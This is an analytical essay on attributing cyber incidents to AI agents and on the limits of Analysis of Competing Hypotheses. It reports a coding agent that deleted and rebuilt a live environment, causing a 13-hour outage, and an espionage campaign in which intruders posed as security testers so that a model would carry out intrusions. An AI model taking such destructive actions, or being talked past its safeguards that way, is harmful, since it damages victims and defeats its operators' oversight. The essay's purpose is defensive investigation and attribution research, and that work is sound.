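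All three behaviour experts doubted that the timing of activity was reliable evidence of an AI agent, mainly because it is so easy to mimic. One added that an agent with no deadline could work through a job in ordinary steps at an ordinary pace, so there may be no difference to find. Interviewees mentioned an AI agent that had worked on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but ordinary scripts also run all night and have done for decades.

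Traffic to model providers has a firmer physical basis as evidence, because the most capable models need large clusters of specialised chips that only a few companies operate. An agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting one of those companies. A cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the traffic is a poor guide to wrongdoing, because so many software developers now produce it in their normal work.

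Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or rent tools, and those purchases can surface on criminal marketplaces. An AI agent that carries out every stage itself would leave no such trail, so its absence could be evidence of an agent. But analysts may also see no trail because they haven't found it yet.

Some interviewees were sceptical of the whole exercise. A software engineer said it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people who use the same devices and accounts, and recommended treating agents as human intruders. That is sensible advice for a team trying to stop an attack. According to one interviewee, the teams that monitor company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it. But it matters for attribution, and without those records nobody has the data to test the ratings. The ratings are expert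 opinions from before the Hugging Face intrusion, when, according to the study, there was no confirmed case to test them on.

### Telling an agent from a fault

A fault and an AI agent can do identical damage. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, which took a service down for 13 hours. From outside, this would have been hard to tell from a failed update.

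The company's own change records are much more useful. A broken component produces errors, often the same one repeatedly. An agent issues valid commands, under an account somebody gave it, in an order that serves a task. A script also issues valid commands, so the best evidence is probably what happened after a command failed. A script will stop or repeat itself, while an agent tends to try something else. This separates agents from faults fairly well, but it doesn't separate them from people, who also try something else.

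An engineer's mistake is harder to distinguish, because it too consists of valid commands from an authorised account. Investigators would need to know whether a person or an agent was using the account at the time. Even then, both can be at fault. The study also attributes the Amazon outage to developers who let agents change code without review.

### Was it an AI, and was anyone directing it?

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate two questions: whether the operator, the thing that carried out the technical steps, was an AI agent, and whether anyone was directing it. Because states and criminals also use agents, showing that the operator was an AI agent rules out only a plain malfunction among the main explanations. The distinction between the AI hypothesis and AI used as a tool depends on whether anyone was directing the agent.

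Most technical traces help only with the first question. Speed, thoroughness, custom-written code and traffic to a model provider all come from how an agent works, which is much the same whoever set its aim. Only two of the 12 traces in the table above bear mainly on direction. One is users' transcripts, which can include the instructions a system received. The other is a system's misleading explanations, which an investigator can recognise only by comparing them with what the system was supposed to do.

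An AI agent can do most of the tactical work in an intrusion that people direct, as in an espionage campaign from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the intruders used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The intruders had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second.

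People still ran the campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. That human review is enough to make this a human operation that used AI as a tool. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign was "not fully automatic". People also built the framework, which Klein considers the hardest part.

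Retellings of the campaign have obscured the role of human approval. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute, describes the campaign as "fully automated" and "self-directed". A victim with only its own logs could easily have made the same mistake, because it would have seen machine speed and common open-source tools but no sign of human approval.

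Some signs of direction were visible, but only to someone who could see the whole campaign. Taken together, the targets made sense as choices by an intelligence service. Klein also told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Timing is weak evidence that an agent is operating, but it may be better evidence that people are supervising one, since an agent that has to wait for approval will be active when its supervisors are working.

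### How well did Anthropic support its attribution?

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, but Anthropic's public report gives almost no evidence for this. Good incident reports usually include indicators of compromise, hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for signs of the same attack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that this report had none. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that it lacked even an "attribution hint".

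Klein later gave CyberScoop some reasons: overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state groups, targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, and the working hours. The company had shared indicators privately with partners, and Klein said further evidence could not be made public. The overlaps could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check them. The hours and the holiday are weaker evidence, because they would fit a criminal group in the same country just as well.

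Anthropic was in an excellent position to know that an agent did most of the work and that people were directing it, because it hosts Claude and could read the instructions. It could not see as directly who those people worked for, so its claim about their employer deserves less trust. Even on the agent's role, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that the public still didn't know how often humans had to intervene. An AI company also has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear.

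### Records that could show who was in charge

The evidence about direction is mostly in records that the victim doesn't hold.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and session logs | The company hosting the model | What task someone gave the agent, and whether anyone approved later steps |
| Account, payment and login details | The same company, plus banks and cloud providers | Who opened the account, who paid and where they connected from |
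| Password and access-key records | The organisation that issued them | Who was supposed to have the credentials, and when their use changed |
| Test and deployment records | The developer, or the customer running the agent | Whether an agent was active at the time, and within what limits |
| The agent's recorded reasoning | The developer or customer, if they kept it | What the agent treated as its task, and why it took a step |

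Session logs are probably the most valuable of these, because they can show whether the aim came from a person. Human direction is sometimes a matter of degree. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expects many incidents in which a person sets a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods that nobody suggested or authorised. Investigators would then want to know whether the instructions named the victim or implied a break-in, and whether anyone saw what the agent was doing and let it continue.

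Recorded reasoning needs more care, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that led to its actions, and the model may have been wrong about its situation. In the 2025 campaign, the intruders told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Its reasoning, read alone, could well have suggested an authorised test. Account records can also mislead, because they identify a customer, but someone else may be using a stolen login.

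One company's records will also not always be enough. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the security company's analysis of the 2025 campaign, argues that a campaign may involve models from several providers, each of which sees only a fragment that looks reasonable. It proposes that providers, large companies and governments share more information. But one investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

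### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a willing provider may not know which of its huge number of session logs to check, because a victim's report doesn't identify the session involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match the report to the session. It defines agent attribution as using an agent's observed behavior to identify the operator that deployed it.

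One method uses distinctive markers called canaries. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker into a conversation or web page that the agent is using. In the simplest version, the marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference code in a customer support message. The authorised body notes when the agent read it, then asks the model provider to search a narrow period of its logs for the marker. A match identifies the session and, through it, the account.

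For operators who may be trying to hide, the researchers put the marker in the content's meaning, for example a particular combination of topic and tone, so that it survives rewording. They report near-perfect detection with the simple markers when the operator isn't hiding, and say the meaning-based markers held up against attempts to defeat them.

The method works only if the agent is still active and reading something the authority can change, so it can't help with an intrusion discovered weeks later. The provider also has to keep logs and cooperate. Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, where no outside provider has a log to search. Finding the account is only a first step in establishing whether a person directed the agent. If the account belongs to a research lab or an ordinary business, investigators still have to read the instructions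 to find out whether anyone there asked for what happened.

Still, a direct route from victim to provider would help when each holds only part of the evidence. The researchers note that this happened in the Hugging Face case, where the incident was attributed only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's connected.

### Why the same traces will mean less over time

The diagnosticity of a trace changes as people change their tools. Suppose that an inhuman pace shows up in 90 percent of intrusions by agents, directed or not, and in 1 percent of intrusions that people carry out by hand. Let *u* be the share of state and criminal operations that use agents. The likelihood ratio for the AI hypothesis against a state or criminal operation is then

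$$\frac{0.90}{0.90u + 0.01(1-u)}$$

If 5 percent of those operations use agents, the ratio is about 16.5, which is strong evidence. At 50 percent it is about 2, and at 90 percent it is 1.1, which is almost no use as evidence. These figures are invented, but any trace that comes from the way agents work will follow the same pattern. An analyst who learned in 2024 that machine speed points to something unusual could badly misjudge a case today, even after identifying the evidence itself correctly.

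Adoption seems to be well under way. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and reports about it, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, compared with one under the 2025 espionage report. The labels don't show what each group did or how much it relied on agents, so they can't be used to estimate *u*.

The decline affects only the comparison with people. A series of purposeful commands issued faster than a person could manage still distinguishes an agent from a failed disk just as well. Evidence of direction should also keep its value, because a log showing that a person chose the victim means the same thing however many other groups use agents.

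### False claims that "the AI did it"

Once runaway AI agents are a believable explanation for security incidents, some people will have reasons to blame them falsely. A government caught spying could do so to avoid sanctions, and a criminal group might do so to send investigators to question software companies. An employee who deleted the wrong files could blame a coding assistant. None of them needs to prove the story, since doubt may be enough to delay a response.

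People already pose as AI agents in less serious settings. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees described a social media platform meant only for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people were operating or directing a significant proportion of the accounts. The interviewees also warned that dramatic stories of AI "going rogue" can serve a company's marketing. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that investigators of a possible loss of control have to ask "what?" before "who?", because the behaviour may come from a misaligned system, a system hijacked by a person, normal operation in unusual conditions, or a person staging it.

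Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that the Chinese state hackers in the 2025 campaign used a closely monitored American model when they could have built their own. She thought they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send a message to Washington. This is speculation, and the group may simply have wanted the best tool available. Still, an intruder may want investigators to find signs of AI.

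Investigators can avoid being misled by giving little weight to anything the suspect could have produced, such as a note in the code or a public statement that an agent acted alone. A developer or customer would have been running a real runaway agent, so there should usually be a session whose actions and times match the victim's records, and a task that explains how it started. If no provider can find such a session, it is less likely that an agent acted alone, though a model running on private hardware might leave no such record.

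The companies that hold these records also have a stake in the outcome. A developer whose agent broke into another firm may face lawsuits and new regulation, and it would be better off if the culprit turned out to be a foreign government. A developer's statement that it found nothing therefore carries more weight if someone independent has searched the logs.

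## Scoring the explanations with analysis of competing hypotheses

Investigators trying to establish who caused an incident usually have several partial clues, most of which fit more than one explanation. ACH combines these clues in a matrix, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps for building the matrix and drawing a conclusion from it.

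An invented incident shows how the steps work. A defence logistics network, which schedules routine deliveries to military bases and holds nothing secret, stops working for nine hours. Nobody claims responsibility. Investigators establish four facts:

1. Someone or something moved between several networks with valid stolen credentials.
2. Ten days later, nobody has demanded a ransom or offered stolen data for sale.
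3. Logs show thousands of short automated actions around the clock.
4. The methods were advanced, but the target was of little value.

### From clues to a matrix

In step 1, analysts list possible answers to a question. The question here is what took the network down, and the possible answers are a state, criminals, a malfunction and AI. To keep the example small, one AI column covers both an agent that escaped from a developer's test and an agent that exceeded its task in ordinary use. The team also leaves out the catch-all category for now.

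In step 2, analysts list the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation. Heuer counts missing evidence, and also the analysts' own assumptions, such as how a foreign government behaves, because these often drive the final judgment. For each explanation, analysts ask what they should be seeing if it were true. If they don't see it, they ask whether it never happened, whether someone is hiding it, or whether nobody has looked. Heuer's example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark. The missing ransom demand is the same kind of clue.

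Step 3 turns the two lists into a matrix. Analysts take one item of evidence and judge how consistent it is with every explanation before moving on to the next. Heuer thinks this may be the most important step, because working across a row shows whether an item is diagnostic. He illustrates this with a made-up matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every answer, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful evidence, because they would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate.

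Heuer leaves the notation to the analyst. A common version, which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, has five ratings. They run from −2 for highly inconsistent, through 0 for neutral or not applicable, to 2 for highly consistent. Analysts then add up only the negative ratings. For the logistics network, the matrix might look like this:

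| Evidence | State | Criminals | Malfunction | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Movement between networks with valid stolen credentials | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2. No ransom demand or data sale after ten days | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Thousands of short automated actions around the clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Advanced methods spent on a target of little value | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−2** | **0** |

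A broken component doesn't steal credentials, so the first row counts heavily against a malfunction. Criminals usually want money, so ten days of silence counts slightly against them. The automated actions could come from an intruder's script, a program stuck in a loop or an AI agent, so they don't count against any explanation. States and criminals would not normally use scarce skills on this network. A malfunction has no methods or target, so its last rating is 0.

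In step 4, analysts refine the matrix: they reconsider the wording of the explanations, add any factor that is influencing their thinking but isn't in the table, and move items with no diagnostic value to a separate list. Moving the automated actions could be a mistake, even though they are consistent with all four explanations. If few states and criminals use AI agents, nonstop automation may be many times more probable under the AI hypothesis than under the others. The matrix has a 2 in that row beside three 1s, but analysts don't add up the positive ratings, so the difference doesn't affect the scores.

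### Adding up the evidence against

In step 5, analysts work down the columns, trying to disprove each explanation, and draw up a tentative ranking. In the logistics case, AI comes first with a score of 0, a state comes second, and criminals and a malfunction tie for last.

Heuer gives little weight to evidence in favour of an explanation for two reasons. First, such evidence may fit rival explanations equally well, so no amount of it proves the explanation true, whereas one item that really conflicts with the explanation may be enough to reject it. Second, people look for support for what they already believe and give it too much weight, and a rule that ignores such support counters that bias.

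Analysts can take this rule too far. Niemoczynski notes that Pherson presents ACH as an application of the work of Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues reply that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. An attribution is a claim about one event, and evidence rarely rules it out completely. Ten days without a ransom demand makes a criminal gang less likely, but the gang may be slow to send one.

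Heuer is more careful with the count of minuses than some of his followers. He calls it a rough ranking, because some items of evidence matter more than others. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he writes. If analysts disagree with the ranking, he says, they must have left out something that matters to them and should go back and add it.

### Removing an item or changing a rating

In step 6, analysts take the tentative ranking and ask how far it depends on a few items that could be wrong, misleading or open to another reading. They finish with a list of things to recheck. In the logistics case, they can go through the possible changes one at a time:

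| Change | State | Criminals | Malfunction | AI | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | AI |
| Remove the stolen credentials | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | AI and malfunction |
| Remove the missing ransom demand | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | AI |
| Remove the automated actions | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | AI |
| Remove the low-value target | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | AI and state |
| Rate the low-value target as neutral for a state | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | AI and state |

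The last change is easy to defend, because a logistics system may well connect to networks that a spy would want to reach. The hostile-AI explanation's lead over the state explanation therefore depends on one debatable rating. Its lead over the malfunction explanation depends on whether the credentials were stolen, because much of the case against a malfunction disappears if an administrator had given them to a badly configured program.

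Robinson's *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) offers a more formal version of this test. It measures the value of an item of evidence by how much the conclusion changes when analysts remove it. The usual alternative is to value whatever makes the leading explanation more certain, which encourages analysts to keep confirming what they already think. By Robinson's measure, the credentials and the low-value target are the items to recheck.

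But in this case the removal test can't do much to challenge the AI explanation. The AI column has no minuses, so removing evidence can only help the other explanations catch up. To move AI out of first place, the team has to lower one of AI's ratings or add new evidence. Robinson also applies the measure to evidence that analysts don't yet have, which is more useful here. Suppose the team asks the main AI companies to search their logs, and none of them finds a session that matches the intrusion. A new row with a −1 for AI would put it level with the state explanation, and a −2 would put it behind. The search would probably be more useful than another week on the four facts the team already has.

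In step 7, analysts report the relative likelihood of every explanation and say why they rejected the less likely ones. Heuer concedes that many analysts dislike doing this because it makes a report longer and less persuasive, and a reader may seize on one of the rejected explanations. In step 8, the last step, analysts write down what would change their minds. For the logistics network, that could be a late ransom demand, or the same credentials turning up in an attack on a more valuable system. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to explain such an event away if it happens.

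### Why the AI hypothesis comes first

The AI hypothesis ranks first because none of the evidence contradicts it, and that is mainly because it predicts so little. Analysts know roughly what states and criminals want, so they can say when an incident doesn't fit. They don't know what to expect from an AI agent with an unknown task. It could attack a valuable target or a worthless one, and it could take data or not. If the team changed every rating in the AI column to 0, marking all the evidence as irrelevant to the hypothesis, AI would still rank first.

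Mandel and colleagues show the same problem with two columns of invented ratings. One explanation has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, and the other has four ratings of 0 or 1 and one of −1. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because its only negative rating is −1 rather than −2, even though hardly any of the evidence supports it.

The catch-all category shows the problem even more clearly. If the team had included a "none of the above" column, it would also have had no minuses, because no evidence can conflict with a cause that nobody has described. ACH would have ranked it level with AI. The problem isn't limited to these two explanations. If the team reworded "a state" as "a state whose aims we don't understand", the low-value target would no longer count against that explanation, and it would also score 0.

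Bayes' rule doesn't favour vague explanations in this way. Suppose one explanation makes ten outcomes equally likely, at 10 percent each, while a rival gives one of those outcomes a probability of 40 percent. If that outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio favours the rival by 4 to 1. An explanation that allows for everything has to divide its probability among many outcomes, so it becomes less probable relative to one that gave the observed outcome a higher probability. In an ACH matrix, an analyst could reasonably write "consistent" in both cells, and the matrix wouldn't record the difference. Four independent items that are each three times as probable under one explanation as under another give a combined ratio of 81 to 1, but ACH could score the two explanations as equal.

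Niemoczynski's version of the objection is that the explanation with the least evidence against it may be one that nobody has properly tested, and that treating it as probable for that reason is an argument from ignorance. This fits the logistics case well, because all four facts came from the ordinary work of investigating an intrusion, not from a search for an AI agent.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and India then tested them. Heuer advises analysts to ask, before they write that there is no evidence of something, whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true. The same question works in reverse for the AI column. Even if no AI agent had acted on its own, the team probably wouldn't have seen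 anything by now that contradicted the AI explanation, so the lack of contradiction is very little evidence for it.

Niemoczynski's remedy is to score each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it fits each item of evidence, and to prefer the one with the highest total. He tries this on an invented case in which seismic signals might mean a secret Indian nuclear test. By his count, ACH favours natural seismic activity, which has two items against it, while each of its rivals has three. His scoring favours concealed testing, with 20 points to 15 for natural activity and 11 for no testing. The method gives credit for evidence in favour, which ACH ignores. But concealment can also explain away missing evidence, such as the absence of radioactive traces, so the method may also favour explanations that can fit any evidence. It would probably put AI first in the logistics case too, because an AI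 agent fits all four facts at least moderately well.

A better remedy is to make the AI hypothesis more specific before scoring it. For example, the team could propose that a supplier's coding agent, while working on a delivery schedule, found the credentials in a shared file and used them. That version implies that the supplier was running an agent that night, that the file existed and that the agent's logs show the connection. The team can check each of these, and the results could disprove the hypothesis.

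None of this makes the AI hypothesis improbable. A team that began by assuming a person was in charge has at least had to consider the alternative, and Heuer says that analysts who use ACH commonly become less sure of their first answer. That is a good reason to investigate the AI explanation, but it isn't enough to justify announcing it.

### What does "consistent" mean?

ACH depends on judging whether evidence is consistent with an explanation, but it doesn't define "consistent". Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, list three things analysts might take it to mean: how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, how probable the explanation is given the evidence, or how well the two seem to match.

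Nonstop automated activity is quite probable if an AI agent was at work, but that doesn't make an AI agent probable whenever analysts see such activity, because ordinary scripts produce it every day. The activity also matches the popular picture of a runaway AI so well that an analyst judging by resemblance might give it the highest rating without considering scripts.

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, Pope and Jøsang (2005) retell an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer. Sensors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst takes the gas as a sign of uranium enrichment and concludes that the country probably has an enrichment programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines might well have the gas anyway. An analyst who asks only whether krypton is consistent with enrichment may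 overlook this other explanation.

This objection is fairly easy to answer. A British government handbook, which Mandel and colleagues quote, tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If everyone on a team answers that question for every cell, the ratings at least have the same meaning. The team still has to turn the answers into a score, and the usual scoring ignores the cells where the evidence would be likely.

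### Clues that repeat one another

ACH also gives no guidance on how to divide the evidence into rows. The logistics team put the missing ransom demand and the missing data sale in one row. It could just as easily have put them in two rows, each scored −1 for criminals, which would have lowered the criminals' total score from −2 to −3 with no new evidence.

The original matrix already has a less obvious overlap. The missing ransom demand and the low-value target both count against criminals mostly because nobody seems to have made any money. If the network held nothing worth selling, it isn't surprising that nobody tried to sell anything. Counting the two items as one would raise the criminals' score to −1, level with a state. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent.

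A careful team can look for overlaps in step 4 and merge the rows. But most overlaps are partial, and a matrix has no way to count an item as partly new.

### Adding a base rate to the matrix

Mandel and colleagues share the complaint that ACH leaves out priors. A defender of the method can answer that Heuer defines evidence broadly enough to include them. The team can add a row stating that investigators have confirmed very few cases of AI agents breaking into systems without direction. If the team gives AI a −2 in that row, AI drops into a tie with criminals and a malfunction, and a state moves into first place.

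Giving the base rate its own row is better than leaving it out, and it lets colleagues see and challenge the assumption. But the lowest rating is −2, whether the explanation accounts for one incident in 20 or one in 20,000, and two weak clues against a rival explanation cancel that out. A single row can't outweigh a whole column of evidence, which a base rate needs to be able to do.

Heuer's instruction to add whatever is missing also helps only when analysts already feel that something is wrong. If they find it absurd that the hostile-AI explanation ranks first, they will look for the reason and probably think of the base rate, but they may not look if the result excites them.

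Heuer points out that the matrix shows people exactly where they disagree, an advantage that doesn't depend on its scoring. Suppose two analysts fill in the 16 cells separately and differ only on whether a low-value target is evidence against a state attacker. They can then check whether the logistics network connects to anything a spy would want, rather than arguing about Russia or runaway AI in general. But if they disagree instead about how common rogue agents are, their matrices may be identical unless the base rate has its own row.

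### Versions that use probabilities

Several researchers have tried to keep the matrix and replace the scoring. In *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) turn the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities. Each explanation and each item of evidence is a point in the diagram, and a line joins an explanation to an item wherever the matrix has a plus or a minus. Analysts must then give each explanation a prior and say how probable each item is if the explanation is true and if it is false, so that software can calculate the posteriors.

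The network recovers much of what the ratings lose. In the researchers' invented example about attacks on Iranian oil facilities, one item of evidence has a probability of 70 percent if terrorists attack a pipeline and 1 percent if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 70. In the ACH matrix, it gets the same plus as much weaker items. The network can also handle overlapping clues if analysts add a point between the explanations and the evidence. In the logistics case, this could be "the intruder found nothing worth selling", with lines to both the missing ransom demand and the low-value target.

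The drawback is that analysts must supply many more numbers. Valtorta and colleagues offer starting values, but these give a plus and a minus the same probability, so they are useless until analysts replace them. The researchers had also not yet tried the method in real intelligence work.

Pope and Jøsang use subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that can include ignorance. An opinion about a statement has three parts, belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, as well as a base rate *a*. The three parts add up to 1, and the resulting probability is

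$$E = b + au$$

This lets analysts distinguish an untested explanation from a thoroughly tested one. If the base rate for AI is 25 percent, an analyst with hardly any evidence might have belief of 0.1, disbelief of 0.1 and uncertainty of 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 30 percent. Another analyst who has searched every relevant log might have belief of 0.3, disbelief of 0.7 and no uncertainty, which also gives 30 percent. In ACH, the first analyst's lack of testing would appear only as a column without minuses. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* has a similar aim and uses a related theory of belief to represent uncertainty about the weight of each item of evidence.

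Pope and Jøsang also have software calculate diagnosticity from the analysts' other judgments, so analysts don't have to estimate it separately. Their advice on base rates is harder to accept. For events that can happen only once, they recommend giving every explanation the same base rate and strongly discourage anything else because it could bias the result. They advise analysts who think one explanation is rarer to enter their reasons as evidence, which also avoids counting those reasons twice.

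With four explanations, this gives AI a base rate of 25 percent. If the team splits AI into an agent that escaped a test and an agent that exceeded its task, there are five explanations and the two AI ones together get 40 percent. The researchers' medical example shows how much such a choice can change the result. A test is positive for 99 percent of people who have a disease and 2 percent of people who don't. If one person in 100 has the disease, the probability that someone who tests positive has it is one third. If the doctor instead assumes that having the disease and not having it are equally likely before the test, the calculated probability is 98 percent.

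## What experiments show about these techniques

The faults in ACH's scoring would matter less if analysts who used it reached better answers anyway. Intelligence agencies have mostly assumed that they do. The CIA handbook calls ACH "a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cites no evidence for this.

There is little evidence on these techniques. According to a reader's notes on a review of the research, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), there were seven studies with six groups of participants. Only three of those groups included intelligence staff, 69 people in all. The review found that no study had shown an overall benefit from ACH.

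### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Later experiments have been much less favourable to ACH.

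Lehner and colleagues (2008) studied 24 people, 12 of them experienced analysts. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, evidence arrived in stages, and the later stages supported a hypothesis that the early evidence had counted against. The researchers measured bias by testing whether people who were more confident in their first hypothesis also saw more support for it in later evidence. ACH reduced this bias in people with no analytic experience but not in the experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. It didn't make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. With only 24 people spread over four conditions, one or two unusual participants could have changed the result, and some of the control group already knew ACH and may have used it.

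Whitesmith (2019) tested 7 people from UK intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects, in which people weigh an item differently depending on where it comes in a sequence. Order effects matter in attribution because evidence arrives over days or weeks. If investigators first learn that the intruder worked at machine speed, that may affect how they interpret all later evidence.

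The result was similar in a criminal case. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a file that pointed to one suspect and let them choose questions to investigate. Some learned ACH, while the others only read about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than ones that could incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt by similar amounts. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

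The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university staff and students the same completed ratings in three formats. With Heuer's layout, which has explanations across the top, 62 percent chose the answer that people reach if they count only supporting evidence. With plain text, 67 percent chose it, and with the matrix turned so that each explanation had its own row, 39 percent did. Turning the matrix would be a very easy improvement, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

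The researchers then gave Heuer's layout to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 66 percent weighed the evidence on both sides. This result and Lehner's suggest that working analysts have less confirmation bias than Heuer assumed, which would leave ACH little to correct. They may have less of it because agencies have taught Heuer's ideas for decades.

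### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed evidence comes from a test that Mandel and colleagues gave to 50 trainees at a UK intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. A random half took a half-day ACH course before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. Everyone got the same puzzle, in which a region has four tribes: Acanda (5 percent of the population), Bango (20 percent), Conda (30 percent) and Dengo (45 percent). The government has picked up a man at random, and the analyst has to judge which tribe he belongs to from 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he speaks. The analyst knows how common each trait is in each tribe. The man has taken a truth serum, so his answers are true.

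If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives Conda 46 percent, Dengo 31, Bango 15 and Acanda 8. The ACH group missed these figures by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group by 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers would have missed by 33. Both groups were about equally poor at ranking the tribes.

Two crude strategies would have beaten both groups. An analyst who wrote 25 percent for every tribe would have missed by 13.5 points, and one who ignored all 12 traits and copied the population shares would have missed by 9.5.

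Much of the error came from the unpacking effect that support theory predicts. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the control group. When the same people judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to 95 percent with ACH and 98 percent without it. Mandel had earlier found a larger effect among undergraduates, whose forecasts for terrorist attacks by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times their forecast for terrorist attacks overall.

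ACH did help analysts judge how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe. The ACH group's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real value, compared with 0.17 for the control group. But ACH users who rated the traits well were no more accurate about the tribe than those who rated them poorly, whereas in the control group better ratings went with better answers. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH directs attention to one item at a time and then offers only a crude way of combining the items.

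The puzzle's figures show how crude the method is. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 for each fact about the man that is true of only 10 percent of its members, and −1 for each that is true of 25 percent. All four tribes then score −7, so someone who applies the method perfectly rates them equally, although Conda is nearly six times as probable as Acanda.

### What happened to the base rates

Dhami and colleagues went through the same analysts' written work to see how they reached their answers. Some of the control group's notes were too brief to assess on every point, so the totals vary.

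| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 traits as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the traits were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
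| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The result for base rates matters most for attribution. All participants could see the population shares in the puzzle, and about half of the control group used them without prompting. In the ACH group, 22 of 25 participants did not use them, probably because no step in ACH requires it.

Leaving out the base rates changes which tribe is most probable. If the four tribes were equally common, the 12 traits would make Acanda the most probable, at 36 percent, just ahead of Conda at 33 percent. With the real population shares included, Acanda falls to 8 percent and last place because it is the rarest tribe.

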